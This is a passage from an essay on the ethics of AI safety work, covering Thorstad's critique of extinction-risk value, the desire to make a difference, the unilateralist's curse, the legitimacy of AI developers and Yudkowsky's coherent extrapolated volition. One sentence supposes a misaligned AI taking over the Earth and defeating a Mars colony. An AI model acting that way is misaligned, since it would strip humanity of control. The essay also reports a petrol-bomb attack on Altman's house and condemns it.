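Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing these risks has astronomical value, far beyond anything we could do about poverty or disease. In his model, reducing them can still be very valuable. If the risk stays at 20% forever, the contribution of the newcomer who removes 1.4 in 100,000 is worth about 0.00007 of a century. A century with 8 billion people contains 800 billion years of life, so she saves about 58 million years of life in expectation. That is a lot for one career, if the 1.4 in 100,000 is right, but it is far less than 10²² lives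 a second.

The usual reply is that the danger won't last. Ord and others think humanity is passing through a "time of perils", in which we have powerful technology but haven't yet learned to control it. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, survivors can expect about a thousand safe centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries instead of a tenth of one. (The text of *High risk, low reward* gives 160, but the paper's table and formula give 16.) The gain is this large only if the danger ends soon and almost completely. It falls to 0.4 centuries if the danger lasts twenty centuries, and to 1.6 if the later risk is 1% instead of 0.1%.

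Thorstad doubts the common reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. People hope that humanity will become wiser, but they say little about how this would reduce the risk by so much. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will choose to spend more on safety. In his model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most people who fear extinction this century expect it from new technology. He also assumes that societies allocate their resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids, but a misaligned AI that had taken over the Earth could presumably defeat a colony on Mars too.

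Thorstad sets aside the most important reply here, that AI itself might end the dangerous period. A well-aligned system could perhaps detect engineered diseases or prevent wars, which would make surviving the arrival of AI worth far more than surviving an ordinary century. Many people in the field hope for something like this. But in Bostrom's version, which Thorstad mentions, a single power takes charge of civilisation, and many people would consider that dangerous in itself. The system would also have to keep the risk very low for many centuries.

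### A small chance of a very large difference

If a newcomer lowers the risk by 1.4 in 100,000, there is a 99.9986% chance that her career has no effect on whether the catastrophe happens. By contrast, someone who pays for malaria nets can be fairly confident of saving a life. Hilary Greaves told 80,000 Hours that people who want to be sure of making some difference shouldn't work on preventing extinction, because their own contribution is very unlikely to change the outcome.

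Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that this desire conflicts with benevolence, which they define as wanting the world to be better. They imagine Jon, who can help after a landslide. If the landslide is severe, he will save six people and fourteen will die. If it is mild, he will save two and one will die. Jon hopes for the severe one because he will make a bigger difference by saving more people, but someone who cared only about the victims would hope for the mild one.

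Jon can't choose the landslide, so his preference does no damage. Under uncertainty, a similar preference can lead to worse choices. Suppose, to invent a case, that a coin toss will decide how many people survive an accident:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 survive | 10 survive |
| Safe action | 1 | 11 |
| Risky action | 12 | 2 |

The safe action saves one person for certain. The risky action saves twelve people on heads but leads to eight more deaths on tails, so someone who dislikes risk in her own contribution will avoid it. But the total number of survivors is equally likely to be 1 or 11 with the safe action, and 2 or 12 with the risky one. Anyone who cares only about how many people survive should therefore choose the risky action, however cautious they are. The risky action stochastically dominates the safe one, and Greaves and colleagues show that people who dislike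 risk in their own contribution will sometimes choose the dominated option.

Preferring to be sure of making a difference can also lead a group to save fewer people. Suppose exactly one of a hundred research teams will find a cure that saves 200 people, but nobody knows which. A hundred donors can each back a different team or save one person for certain. If they all want to be sure of making a difference, they each take the certain option and together save 100 people. If they had all backed the research, they would have been certain to save 200.

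AI safety partly resembles the donors' case. On the simple headcount estimate at the start, each of 1,000 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and together they have a 1 in 10 chance. If they all leave because each person's chance is too small, the world loses that 1 in 10 chance. Unlike the donors, though, the group isn't certain to succeed even when everyone takes part, and it has a 90% chance of making no difference.

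One response, suggested in *Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is to compare the worst result of an action with the worst result of doing nothing, and the best with the best. In the coin example, the risky action then adds two survivors in both comparisons and beats the safe one. The post also suggests no longer treating inaction as the special default, which is attractive here because people disagree so much about what would happen if the group did nothing. But the revised views can favour long shots even more strongly than maximising expected value does, which is awkward for anyone who adopted them out of caution.

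Greaves and colleagues object only to describing the desire to make a difference oneself as benevolence. They don't claim that the desire is wrong. A person may want her life to have a certain meaning, and it is easier to find meaning in a patient she cured than in a tiny reduction in risk. Their argument also doesn't apply to someone who prefers the malaria nets because she expects them to save more lives. The coin has known odds, but the 1.4 in 100,000 depends on a guess about what each doubling achieves and a guess that the work does more good than harm, and she may think both are too generous.

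## When should a small group not act on its own judgement?

A person who guesses that her work on AI does more good than harm may be wrong. If many well-meaning people can each act alone on such a guess, there is a good chance that at least one of them will be wrong and act, so as a group they will act too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

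One of their examples is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had hardly any wild rabbits, although many settlers could have introduced them. In 1859 a rich grazier called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin's decision was enough to cause this damage, however many other landowners had decided against importing rabbits.

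### Ten parties and one mistake

Suppose ten research groups have each discovered a method that would do more harm than good if anyone published it. All ten care only about the common good, and each has just a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group publishes is

**1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.**

The chance grows quickly with the number of groups:

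| Groups able to publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

The most optimistic group makes the decision for everyone, even though nobody here is selfish or biased towards publishing, and the groups' estimates may be right on average. Bidders at an auction have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. The person who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it, and so pays too much.

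The value of one group's restraint depends on what others might do, as with the chemists who might replace George. If a group that was about to publish holds back, the chance of publication falls from 100% to 37% when nine other groups could still publish, but only to 92% when fifty could.

The curse also works in reverse, when any one party can block a good action. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, for example, can block a resolution that the other four support. If ten parties must all agree to a good action, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will block it.

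An AI slowdown that depends on every leading developer can be undone by one overconfident developer, who can create a dangerous system and thereby break the agreement not to build it. Both forms of the unilateralist's curse therefore favour building. Researchers could guard against overconfidence by giving each other a veto over publication, but they would lose many useful papers.

### Ways to lift the curse

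The ten groups could first discuss the decision with each other, since nine of them might be able to show the tenth its mistake. Bostrom and colleagues warn that this won't always work. The groups may not know who the others are, the discussion may itself spread the dangerous information, and people often still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

A group can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks an item is worth, because she will win only if everyone else values it less. A research group can ask what it would believe if it learned that nobody else wanted to publish. In one version of the model, the true values of possible actions and the errors in judging them both average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone deciding alone should act whenever her estimate is above 0. If two people could act, each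 should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four people the threshold rises to about 1. Few real decisions come with numbers like these, but a group should still require a higher estimate when others could also act.

The last remedy is for each group to keep its opinion but let somebody else decide. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would cut the chance of harmful publication from 40% to 5%. A majority vote would cut it to about 3 in a million, because at least six groups would have to make the same mistake. Where a vote is impractical, a group can follow existing laws and customs, or imagine how the others would vote and act on the likely result.

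The vote reduces the risk so much only because the groups' mistakes are independent. If all ten groups learned from the same teachers and read the same blogs, they might all make the same mistake. In the extreme case, either every group makes the mistake or none does, and the vote leaves the risk at 5%. So consulting others in the AI safety field may protect a group less than consulting the same number of independent groups would.

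It is also unclear who should vote. A vote limited to those able to act leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. For example, a vote among frontier developers on whether to build more powerful AI would exclude everyone who had declined to start such a company because of the danger, as well as the billions of people the result would affect.

### The people who were right to ignore everyone

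*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, objects that people already defer too much. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to them presumably thought that nobody should leak them, so Ellsberg would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote.

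"The Unilateralist's Curse" concedes that the historical record doesn't clearly favour conformity. But it suggests that people may be more likely to remember the lone acts that turned out well, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote on leaking the Pentagon Papers if outsiders had been included. Past societies may also have suppressed independent action so strongly that the curse, which leads to more of it, happened to bring them closer to the right amount.

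One reader of the post gave a better answer, that the curse arises only among people who want the same thing. Some of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers revealed, and slaveholders' disapproval gave Tubman no reason to doubt herself. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher needn't worry much if an AI company's investors disagree with her, but she should worry if most other safety researchers do. It also matters whether people can undo a mistake. A hospital could have given up handwashing if it hadn't helped, but nobody could recapture all of Austin's rabbits once they had spread.

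Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the dangers. Individual caution matters more where no such check exists, as with rare disasters, weakly regulated industries and new technologies. He thought future AI belonged in all three categories.

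### "Who elected you?"

A second objection is that even a group that never made mistakes would have no right to decide for everyone else. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) applies this objection to AI systems, arguing that imposing a solution on people would be illegitimate even if one could predict its effects.

In November 2025, a *60 Minutes* interviewer asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. He replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). He also told CBS News that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI.

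The same question applies to the wider field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who live and work near each other in a few cities, date each other and depend on the same donors. One donor, Coefficient Giving, had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer is part of the network it criticizes. METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving and from the developers whose models it tests. Transformer found that people generally handled such ties in good faith, but thought the ties could let a few ideas dominate the field.

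Some insiders agree. Experts interviewed for Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) named insularity as one of the community's biggest mistakes. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that outsiders can't easily tell the field's stated motives from a plan to gain power. Daniel Filan of METR said that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might think something was going wrong.

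Others object to what the field studies. In a 2023 *Science* article, excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson wrote that researchers couldn't answer critical questions about AI with the field's mainly technical agenda. Few women work in the field, particularly in technical roles, although a 2025 poll found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

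Readers who replied to Transformer thought some of this was out of date. Training programmes now advertise to outsiders, many of their graduates publish at the main academic conferences, and Britain's AI Security Institute has offered £15 million in grants, partly to involve established academics. These changes should help with the curse, because people from different backgrounds are less likely to share blind spots. They do less for legitimacy, because peer review can make a researcher's claims more reliable without entitling her to decide what happens to everybody else.

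### An attempt to ask humanity

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to answer the legitimacy objection in 2004, long before there was any prospect of building a superintelligence. At the time, he still hoped that his own institute would build the first one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), he asked what the builders should tell a superintelligence to do, given that they are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

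Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agreed and leave options open where they didn't. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

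He meant this only as a starting point, which humanity's improved wishes could replace entirely. That is his answer to objections such as the one in *SIAI CV critique*, that he was fixing a final state for the human future. He refused to write a bill of rights into the system because he expected at least three out of ten rights to be mistakes. To test his plan, he imagined that al-Qaeda was about to build a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would advise its programmers to consult everyone's deeper wishes instead of imposing their own beliefs, so he thought he should do the same.

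Yudkowsky acknowledged the gaps in his proposal. He wrote that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", and that a selfish 80% of people might vote to exclude the other 20%. To guard against a horrifying result, he considered appointing a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the system off, but could not change the outcome. He called part of the essay obsolete two days after writing it.

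Later accounts add two practical doubts. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* notes that people's values may not converge however much they learn. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the plan only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals.

Using predicted wishes in place of consent is also a problem. Yudkowsky says that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following someone's deeper wishes while that person is protesting, but he makes an exception for a superintelligence because it could predict those wishes far better. However, the builders would have to switch it on before it could consult anyone, and real people might object to that. Yudkowsky's plan could stop builders from imposing their values through the AI's goals, but it couldn't give them permission to build it. The imagined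 vote that Bostrom and colleagues suggest has a similar weakness, because the person who wants to act also predicts how everyone else would vote.

### If they stood aside, who would decide?

The usual defence of acting without permission is that inaction doesn't return the choice to humanity. If Anthropic's founders had never started a company, Altman, Musk and executives at Google would still have made decisions about powerful AI, and nobody elected them either. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told a podcast that there is "a certain randomness" to which few people end up leading. He could add that the alternative leaders owe their positions to chance too.

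This is a good reply to critics who compare the group with an ideal public decision. Anthropic's founders didn't take away a public vote on superintelligence in 2021, because nobody was offering the world one. The reply shows that their rivals had no better right to decide than they did, but it doesn't show that they had any special right themselves.

The argument that someone else would otherwise make the decision is much weaker where the group had a third option, such as informing the public or supporting a law. Amodei's answer on *60 Minutes* led him to call for regulation. If a law could take some of these decisions away from companies, he can't defend making them himself just by pointing out that Altman would make them otherwise. He also has to show that he is trying to bring about such a law, or that it would come too late.

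People working in the field neglected this option for years. Transformer reports that many of them preferred private meetings with executives and officials, partly because they feared that public attention would start a race. Yudkowsky, who once planned to build AI on humanity's behalf, now asks the public to stop its development. His colleague Nate Soares toured to promote their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in February 2026 the two met Senator Bernie Sanders.

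Appealing to the public may not work. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, while a pro-industry political network reported raising more than $75 million. Laws and government orders can also be short-lived. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* points out that President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and that the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act. These are reasons not to rely on public action alone, but they don't excuse a group that never tried it, particularly since a company can campaign for a law while it builds AI.

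The public may also have other priorities. In the 2025 poll, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular movement would drop extinction risk in favour of causes such as stopping new data centres, and would damage the field's reputation with experts. He may be right, but people who would let the public decide only when they expect it to agree with them haven't shown that acting without its agreement is legitimate.

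### Research, advocacy and building

Most safety research needs nobody's permission. If a researcher spends three years on a theory that everyone else considers useless, she mainly wastes her own time and her funder's money. When Yudkowsky's circle began studying alignment, most AI researchers would probably have voted against it, since most academics considered the subject very fringe until quite recently. The circle could reasonably carry on anyway, because others could ignore the results. Publication is different when the results could help someone do harm or speed up AI. A researcher can do such work on her own judgement and still ask others before releasing it. In the early 2000s, scientific journals similarly agreed to screen papers for information that could help people make biological weapons.

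Advocacy for a law has a built-in check, because legislators have to agree and can later change their minds. It is also easier to defend when the group argues in public, where opponents can answer. But campaigners share a reputation that any one of them can damage, so a campaigner who decides how alarming to sound also affects others who had no say in the wording. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted with its new head of public engagement after clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that people would want to shut AI down. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house. The man police arrested had posted in an online forum run by the campaign group PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

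The case for deferring is strongest when the decision is whether to build frontier AI, because one company can do it without the consent of the people it endangers, who may be unable to undo the result. The curse also affects who enters the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that when people think they are safer than their rivals, they have more reason to race the more they fear a catastrophe. If ten worried groups each estimate how much safer they would be, the group with the highest estimate is the most likely to start a company. Its founders should lower that estimate, as a bidder should.

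They could also ask the people who considered starting such a company and decided against it. Those people share the founders' aims and much of their information, so their disagreement should count. If most of them think another developer would make things worse, the founders should stay out under the principle that Bostrom and colleagues propose, even if the founders still believe everyone else is wrong.
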